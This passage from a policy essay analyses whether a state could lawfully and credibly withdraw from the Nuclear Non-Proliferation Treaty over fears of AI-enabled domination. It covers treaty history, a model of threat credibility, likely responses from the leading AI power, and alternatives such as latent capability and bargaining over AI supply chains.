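The other conditions are harder to meet. A gradual shift in favour of concealment is not an event, and it endangers a country only if some hostile neighbour is likely to exploit it. The closest precedent is the discovery in 1991 that Iraq had run a large secret nuclear programme that inspectors had mostly missed. Although this was a distinct event and a serious failure of detection, no party left the treaty over it. Governments instead agreed on wider inspections under the Additional Protocol.

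A state would have a far better case for withdrawal if its neighbour were found to have a nuclear weapons programme, but AI would hardly matter to that case. The ground for withdrawal would be the neighbour's breach, regardless of how it had hidden the programme.

| What the state cites | Extraordinary event? | Related to the subject matter? | Supreme interests in danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's AI can disable the ally's nuclear forces | Yes, once the rival has shown it | Probably, because the state relied on those forces when it gave up the bomb | Yes |
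| A rival's AI lead makes the ally's promise doubtful | Only if something definite happens | Probably, for the same reason | Yes, if the state has a dangerous enemy |
| Economic, cyber or conventional coercion | Often | Usually not, unless it has a nuclear element | Yes, in severe cases |
| AI weakens the detection of secret programmes | Only if a particular failure comes to light | Yes | Only if a hostile neighbour is likely to exploit it |

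### Has anything happened yet?

For most of these notices, the hardest condition to meet is that events "have jeopardized" the state's supreme interests. The harm itself can still be in the future, but something must already have happened to create the danger, and much of what people fear from AI has not happened.

The negotiating history counts against withdrawing because of a forecast. A state that left because it expected a rival to build superintelligence in two years would be relying on the "may arise" wording that Brazil proposed and the other negotiators rejected. Nigeria's proposed wording, "likely to jeopardize," would suit such a state even better. The negotiators did not adopt it either, but that is weaker evidence of what they intended.

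Rusk's NATO example, however, suggests that losing protection can create a present danger even if nobody has yet taken advantage of it. If NATO dissolved, its former members might remain at peace for years, and any attack would still be speculative. Rusk nevertheless thought they might be entitled to withdraw from the NPT.

In its notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, the U.S. State Department went further, treating other countries' unfinished weapons programmes as events that already jeopardized American interests. A government that feared a rival's AI programme could copy this argument almost word for word.

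The argument would be weaker for AI because the American notice cited weapons that already existed. The capabilities of long-range missiles were well understood, whereas specialists disagree about whether AI could ever disable a nuclear arsenal. A rival could also spend heavily on AI for commercial reasons, so its new data centres would be weak evidence of its military plans.

A state could therefore make a sound case for withdrawal once the rival had shown that it could disarm the state's protector, without waiting for an attack. An ambitious AI project alone would not be enough. A successful demonstration is the kind of verifiable fact that Poland and the United States wanted when they opposed Brazil's amendment, even though nobody knows what the rival will do next.

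But by then it might be too late to leave. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a view that AI systems could begin to speed up AI research, and that a decisive lead would soon follow. Goldstein and Salib write that the first country with AGI might be tempted to attack before its rivals caught up. A state that waited for proof would then have to give three months' notice and build a weapon while facing an opponent that could already overpower it. Brazil's wording would have allowed the state to leave earlier, but Article X as adopted allows this only if the state is the sole judge of whether the danger has already arisen.

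### The strongest notice and the best reply

The strongest notice would combine the disabled arsenal with the doubtful ally and leave out economic harm and predictions about future AI. It might read:

> The Government gives notice that it will withdraw from the Treaty in three months. In May a hostile state demonstrated AI systems able to find and disable most of our ally's nuclear forces. In June our ally told us that it could no longer be certain of retaliating if our country were attacked. In July the hostile state demanded part of our territory and threatened to take it by force. We renounced nuclear weapons because our ally's forces protected us. These events have removed that protection and endangered our independence. Inspectors will have full access throughout the notice period.

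Each event has a date, and other governments could check the facts. The ally's admission deals with the problem of proof, and the territorial demand shows that the danger is no longer hypothetical. The offer of access would help show good faith.

The government would still have to decide whether to say that it wanted nuclear weapons. In its 2001 notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States said openly that it had to develop and deploy the missile defences that the treaty banned. If the government were as open about wanting nuclear weapons, its notice would be more convincing than North Korea's, but it would alarm the Security Council.

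The best reply is that the ally's arsenal still deters attack. The hostile state has disabled a few targets in a demonstration, which is much easier than disabling a whole arsenal at once. If IAPS is right that dozens of warheads would survive, the attacker would still risk losing its largest cities. The ally could also make its forces harder to disable. Goldstein and Salib suggest that a country might let more people order a launch, or build systems that would fire automatically after an attack, although they consider these steps extremely dangerous. On this view, the withdrawing state is still protected, though less confident of it, and is leaving because of what AI might do later.

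The second part of the reply is that an AI able to disable a large, well-hidden arsenal could presumably also disable the few warheads the departing state might build. The state would then be leaving the treaty to acquire weapons that could not protect it. This is a serious objection to the policy of withdrawing, but a weaker one to the notice of withdrawal, because Article X requires only that the events have jeopardized the country's supreme interests, not that withdrawal would work. Still, if the government knew that a small arsenal would be useless, others could reasonably question its motives.

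A hostile nuclear-weapon state might add that it had promised not to use nuclear weapons against countries without them. The Governments of the Russian Federation, the United Kingdom, and the United States (1993) set a precedent in April 1993, when they cited their security assurances to North Korea while questioning its reasons for leaving the treaty. Such a promise can address a complaint about a nuclear threat, but not a state's fear of being conquered by AI-controlled drones after its protector's nuclear weapons have stopped working.

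In this hypothetical case, the notice would probably satisfy Article X, mainly because the ally has admitted its doubts and the hostile state has made a demand. The reply would be more convincing without either of those facts.

### What a good case would change

If the state is the sole judge of its reasons, as Joyner argues, even a weak complaint about AI-driven economic coercion would be enough for it to leave, provided the complaint was sincere. The treaty would still require that the events relate to its subject matter and already "have jeopardized" the state's supreme interests, but other governments could enforce these requirements only through how they treated the state afterwards.

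The legal merit of the withdrawing state's case would matter most to governments that had not already taken sides. An ally might support the state whatever reasons it gave, and the hostile power would condemn it regardless. A country deciding whether to keep selling the state reactor fuel, or whether to vote for sanctions, would find it easier to be lenient if the withdrawal notice described a disabled arsenal and an ultimatum than if it described a lost market.

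Sympathetic governments might still hesitate to endorse the withdrawing state's reasons. Only a few countries can build the most advanced AI, so almost any other party to the treaty could say that it had fallen dangerously behind. A government that accepted one withdrawal notice based on AI would want the reasons to be too narrow for dozens of other countries to use. It might therefore recognize the withdrawal without endorsing the reasons for it.

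## Would a threat to leave be believed, and how would others respond?

Other governments would believe a state's threat to leave the NPT over AI-enabled domination if the state would be better off leaving, despite the dangers, than staying. Many states would be better off staying. If a government made such a threat, the country leading in AI would probably try bargaining first, as the United States did with North Korea in 1993. No state is known to have made this threat, so the only evidence about likely responses is how governments have reacted to other threats, exits and weapons programmes.

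### Threatening, giving notice and being out

Threatening to leave carries little risk for a government. The threat breaks no rule of the treaty, and the government can repeat, soften or drop it. The main risk is that other countries stop taking the threat seriously, as may have happened to Iran, which has threatened to leave for two decades without giving formal notice of withdrawal.

Giving notice of withdrawal is more dangerous than threatening to leave, because every opponent then knows the date from which the state could lawfully build a weapon and has three months to prevent it. But the government can still revoke the notice before it takes effect.

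Once a state withdraws, other governments will plan for the possibility that it will build nuclear weapons. The state could rejoin the treaty later, but it would have trouble persuading anyone that it meant to stay.

A government may be bluffing when it threatens to leave the treaty, and even when it gives notice of withdrawal, so other governments have to guess whether it will follow through.

### When leaving would be better than staying

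A threat is credible if the state would prefer to carry it out once the other side had refused its demand. A simple model shows when that would be so. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter:

- Staying in the treaty under domination is worth −40.
- Leaving and obtaining a working deterrent is worth 0.
- Leaving, but having others stop the state first, is worth −100. They might destroy its nuclear plants or occupy the country.
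- Penalties for leaving, such as sanctions, cost another 15 whether or not others stop the state.

If *p* is the chance that others stop the state, leaving is worth −100*p* − 15 on average. The state prefers to leave only if this is better than −40:

−100*p* − 15 > −40, so *p* < 0.25

The state should therefore leave only if the chance of being stopped is below 25 percent. If other governments double the penalties to 30, the limit falls to 10 percent. A state facing much worse domination, so that staying is worth −80, will accept far more risk.

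| | Penalties cost 15 | Penalties cost 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Staying is worth −40 | Leave if the chance of being stopped is below 25% | Below 10% |
| Staying is worth −80 | Below 65% | Below 50% |

Doubling the penalties lowers the limit by 15 percentage points in both rows. Suppose each state thinks there is a 20 percent chance that others would stop it. The doubled penalties keep the first state in the treaty, but the second would stay only if the penalties exceeded 60. Penalties are therefore much better at deterring a government with a doubtful case for leaving than a desperate one.

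The AI leader could instead make staying less bad. If it promised not to interfere in the first state's affairs, and the state believed it, staying might be worth −25 instead of −40. That would lower the limit to 10 percent, as doubling the penalties would. For the desperate state, an assurance that raised the value of staying from −80 to −40 would lower the limit from 65 percent to 25 percent.

Others might suspect a bluff, because a state in the model can gain from a threat it shouldn't carry out. If staying is worth −40 and the chance of being stopped is 40 percent, leaving is worth −55. The state should stay, but it would still gain by convincing the AI leader that it was about to leave. Outsiders can't see how a government values these outcomes, and a bluffing government will also describe its situation as desperate. Giving notice makes the threat more believable because it exposes the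 state to some danger, but it isn't proof, because the state has the right to revoke the notice.

### A threat needs a promise

A state that threatens to leave must also convince others that it will stay if it gets what it wants. Volpe (2018), in *Threatening Proliferation*, describes this as a dilemma for any country that bargains with its ability to build a bomb. The closer it gets to a weapon, the more frightening its threat becomes, but the harder its promise to stop is to believe. He thinks a country is in the strongest position when it first becomes able to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Beyond that point, it must do more and more to show that its intentions are harmless.

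A state's promise not to repeat its threat would be especially hard to believe if the complaint were about AI. The country leading in AI will go on improving its systems, so a state that accepted a concession this year could make the same threat next year. A narrow demand would help because a concession could settle it, whereas no concession would settle a demand that the leader stop being so powerful. Volpe notes that Japan once used its nuclear potential in bargaining with Washington for the return of Okinawa, which the United States had held since the Second World War, and that demand ended once the island was returned. A state could similarly ask the AI leader to drop a territorial claim or restore access to particular AI systems.

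A hint can be enough to start bargaining. President Yoon raised the idea of a South Korean bomb in January 2023, apparently more to influence negotiations with Washington than to commit his country to building one, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Playing With Proliferation* (2024). *Limited Leverage* (Panda and Volpe, 2024) describes the Washington Declaration that followed in April as an exchange in which South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build nuclear weapons and the United States strengthened its security assurances. But Yoon was bargaining with a protector that wanted the alliance to last, and a hostile country leading in AI would have less reason to make concessions.

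### What the AI leader might do

The leader's easiest response would be a promise not to attack or coerce the state, like the assurances the United States gave North Korea in 1993, when North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal.

An assurance about AI would be harder to believe. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two obstacles:

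- **Power shift.** A promise may be sincere while the leader still has something to fear from breaking it. A large enough lead in AI could make the gains from breaking it bigger than any cost.
- **Type shift.** A government's intentions can change, either because new people take office or because power changes the people already there.

North Korea's experience fits the second problem, because George W. Bush's administration was far more hostile to it than Bill Clinton's had been.

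Patell and Guest think reassurance becomes more feasible if adversaries are unsure whether AI could bring such dominance, or whether the United States would abuse it. Making them somewhat less afraid might then be enough. Patell and Guest also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it very difficult or impossible for the leading country to threaten another country's survival. These would do more to satisfy a state considering withdrawal, but some of them depend on technology that does not exist yet.

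Patell and Guest are concerned with preventing war between powerful adversaries. A non-nuclear-weapon state is less able to start such a war, so the leader has less reason to reassure it, though a threat to leave the NPT might give the leader a reason.

The leader could also offer to share the benefits of AI, much as the United States offered North Korea oil and reactors in 1994. It might provide cheap access to its best models, or data centres on the state's own territory. This would ease the problem of economic domination, but it could deepen the state's dependence, since the leader could cut off access later, as happened with North Korea's oil.

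If bargaining failed, the leader would probably turn to sanctions, which it could impose without the Security Council, as the United States did against Iran after 2018. An AI leader could also withhold AI from the departing state. But if it was already withholding it, and this was one of the state's reasons for leaving, the leader would have little left to threaten.

Sabotage is also likely. The computer worm Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2010. Iran was a party to the NPT at the time and had not given notice of withdrawal. A country with a large lead in AI could presumably write better worms, and it could use them without admitting responsibility.

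The last option is a military attack. Bunn and Rhinelander write that the United States was preparing to attack North Korea's reactor and plutonium plant when Carter went there to negotiate. According to the IAEA's date for his visit, North Korea had already suspended its notice of withdrawal by then. In 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, although Iran had not given notice. These cases suggest that attackers respond mainly to nuclear plants and material, and that a notice matters because it makes them expect a bomb. A state with no such plants would probably not provoke an attack by giving notice, but its threat to build a bomb would also be less believable.

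### The leader's nuclear-armed rivals

Rivals of the country leading in AI might sympathise with a state that feared domination, because they would fear it too. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which argues against racing to build superintelligence, warns that a nuclear-armed country falling behind might attack first. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to prefer sabotage. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which any country that tried to dominate others with AI would expect its rivals to disable its AI projects.

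If that deterrence worked, it would also protect non-nuclear-weapon states, giving them less reason to leave the treaty. If it failed, a rival might welcome another nuclear-armed opponent of the leader. Article I would forbid the rival from helping the departing state build nuclear weapons, but the rival could protect that state diplomatically, as China did for North Korea in 1993 and 2003.

That protection would probably have limits. China and Russia voted for sanctions as soon as North Korea tested a bomb. A rival might be more tolerant if it thought its own survival was at stake, but no case in the treaty's history has tested this.

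A withdrawal notice could also make the rivals more nervous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a preventive war is particularly plausible if a country cannot credibly promise not to use AI for domination. If a government announced that such domination had already begun, the rivals would have another reason to doubt the leading country's promises.

### The Security Council

The Security Council would probably discuss the notice and do little else. The United States and China, the countries most likely to lead in AI, are both permanent members. Either could veto any measure against itself, so the Council could not order the leader to remedy the departing state's complaint. The leader's rivals could veto sanctions on that state.

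The UN Security Council took no action when North Korea withdrew in 2003, which supports this prediction. In 1993 the remedy came from direct talks with the United States, the country North Korea was complaining about. A state that complained about AI would probably also have to deal directly with the country leading in AI.

The Security Council would be more likely to act after a nuclear test. It might act before a test if the departing state had few allies and its neighbours feared it, regardless of how good the state's legal case was.

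### Suppliers, allies and neighbours

Suppliers of reactors and fuel would have reason to stop deliveries even if they accepted the state's reasons for leaving, since their goods might help make a weapon. An exit might also make them stricter with everyone else. The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear explosion, according to *A World Without the NPT Redux* (Pilat, 2020).

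An ally that had promised to defend the departing state would probably combine new assurances with threats. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, a study of West Germany's interest in nuclear weapons between 1954 and 1969, Gerzhoy concludes that a protector's guarantees may not be enough, and that it may also have to threaten to abandon its ally. According to Miller's (2016) review, the study's reasoning is that an ally in a dangerous place can never fully trust its protector, so it will want its own bomb however often the protector reassures it.

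The political scientist Alexander Lanoszka disagrees. According to a summary by HCSS, a Dutch think tank, his book *Atomic Assurance* argues that American coercion mattered less than people assume, and that pressure worked better when an ally depended on the United States economically or technologically. If he is right, protectors may gain influence as AI spreads, because an ally whose companies and armed forces relied on American AI models would have a lot to lose by defying Washington.

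An ally's threat to end its protection also deters a state from leaving the treaty only while the state values that protection. A state that was leaving because AI had already made its ally's promise to defend it doubtful would have less to lose.

The United States might even approve of an ally's withdrawal. CSIS (2026) describes a renewed American discussion of "friendly proliferation", the idea that Washington could permit or help some allies to get nuclear weapons. As a presidential candidate in 2016, Donald Trump described Japanese and South Korean bombs as inevitable and potentially good for the United States. An American government might revive this idea if China took the lead in AI, though this is speculation. A state that expected American help would also expect less punishment and a lower chance of being stopped.

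Some neighbours might want to match the departing state. Saudi Arabia promised in 2015 to match Iran's enrichment capability, partly to press the White House for a defence treaty and conventional weapons (Carnegie Endowment, 2017). Others that feared the same AI leader might leave together, which would make it harder for the leader to stop any one of them. In the model, a state for which staying is worth −40 would leave instead of staying if joint action cut its chance of being stopped from 40 percent to 20 percent.

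Other neighbours would fear the new bomb more than the distant AI leader, and might ask the leader for protection. The departing state could then strengthen the power it was trying to resist.

### Three months and the pace of AI

AI could change noticeably during Article X's three-month notice period. METR, which tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow by a factor of about 1.8 in three months, and about tenfold during the twelve-month notice period of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

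The doubling time seems reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more allowance for uncertainty about how long tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The horizons were less certain.

Progress on these tests differs from progress in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on research tasks inside OpenAI. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon, which grew more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicted. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a METR assessment that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March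 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. None of these figures measures a country's ability to dominate another.

Still, rapid AI progress would make the notice period harder to use. Three months is long enough for talks, which took the United States and North Korea only ten days in 1993. But it is probably too short to design and test a way of checking what an AI leader's systems can do, and any agreement about particular systems might be out of date before the withdrawal took effect.

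Faster AI could also change the state's own calculation, making its threat either more or less believable. Suppose the state gives notice when the chance of being stopped is 20 percent, and the leader's progress then raises this to 30 percent. If staying is worth −40, the state should now revoke its notice. But if the same progress makes domination look twice as bad, so that staying is worth −80, the state should be more determined to leave.

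A government that expected its chances to get worse would want to give notice early, but this would weaken its legal case because it would have fewer events to cite. Other governments might take an early notice for a bluff or a pretext, and the state would have little time to change their minds.

### Staying close to a bomb

A state could stay in the treaty and keep a latent capability, meaning it could build a weapon fairly quickly but has not begun to. Bunn and Rhinelander write that the treaty has usually been read as allowing non-nuclear-weapon states to produce plutonium and highly enriched uranium, provided they do not make weapons with them. Such a state keeps its legal standing, its suppliers and its option to leave.

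Governments have often used the possibility of building a bomb as a bargaining tool. Volpe cites a 1975 American intelligence finding that Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea had all done this when asking Washington for more military help or firmer commitments.

Latency alone does not deter attack, as the strikes on Iran in June 2025 showed. It can also look much like preparation for a bomb, especially if the state limits inspections. But for a country that gives inspectors full access and faces no prospect of war, latency is much safer than giving notice of withdrawal.

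### Cheating inside the treaty

A secret programme would avoid the warning that a notice of withdrawal gives, but if others found it, the state would lose most of its legal case and probably most of its sympathisers.

Allison and Herzog write that IAEA inspections, satellites and other national intelligence kept the chance of undetected proliferation low for much of the period after the Cold War. In their "Transformative AI" scenario, rapid progress removes the main technical obstacles to a hidden programme. But a state trying to escape domination by an AI leader would be hiding its programme from the country with the best AI, which would probably be very good at finding it. Cheating is therefore a particularly bad choice for this kind of state, even if AI makes it easier for others.

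### Finding a protector

If another nuclear-armed country promised to protect the state, staying in the treaty could be much less bad, and the state would not have to build anything. The protector would need forces that the AI leader still feared. If AI had made every such promise doubtful, this option would offer little.

The protector and the AI leader might also be the same country. South Korea and Japan rely on the United States, which could dominate them economically without threatening to invade. They might accept that in return for defence against China and North Korea. But Kelly (2026) argues in *Trump is Incentivizing Allied Nuclearization* that American threats against allies encourage them to consider getting their own nuclear weapons. He points out that for two months Americans openly discussed using force against a long-standing partner to get Greenland. An ally that began to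 fear its protector in this way would have to look for a new one or rely on itself.

### Bargaining over AI

Bargaining over AI is the only alternative that deals with the cause of the problem. Some countries have leverage because the country leading in AI needs their goods. A Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI systems use. Withholding these goods would slow an AI programme without breaking the NPT, although the leading country could retaliate.

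*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes a gentler kind of influence. Great powers cannot easily verify one another's claims about AI, so technically capable countries that both sides trust can check and certify those claims. Its examples are South Korea, Singapore and India. This could give a middle power some say over the rules, but it would offer little protection against a leader that no longer cared what others certified.

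A more ambitious course is to stop anyone from gaining such a lead in AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would allow members to take "Protective Actions" against a country that tried to build superintelligence, including limited airstrikes as a last resort. If the leading countries joined, a non-nuclear-weapon state would gain more from such an agreement than from a few bombs of its own. Those countries would have to give up the lead that worries everyone else, so a threat to leave the NPT would be unlikely to persuade them by itself. The threat might be more persuasive if several countries made it together and asked for something the leading countries could deliver.

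For most governments, it makes sense to bargain over AI and strengthen an alliance first, while keeping a lawful latent nuclear capability in case both fail. South Korea and Japan could do all of this, and their advanced nuclear industries would make a threat to leave more credible. A small country with no reactors, no protector and no part in making chips may have more to fear from AI-enabled domination, but few governments would believe it could carry out a threat to build a bomb.
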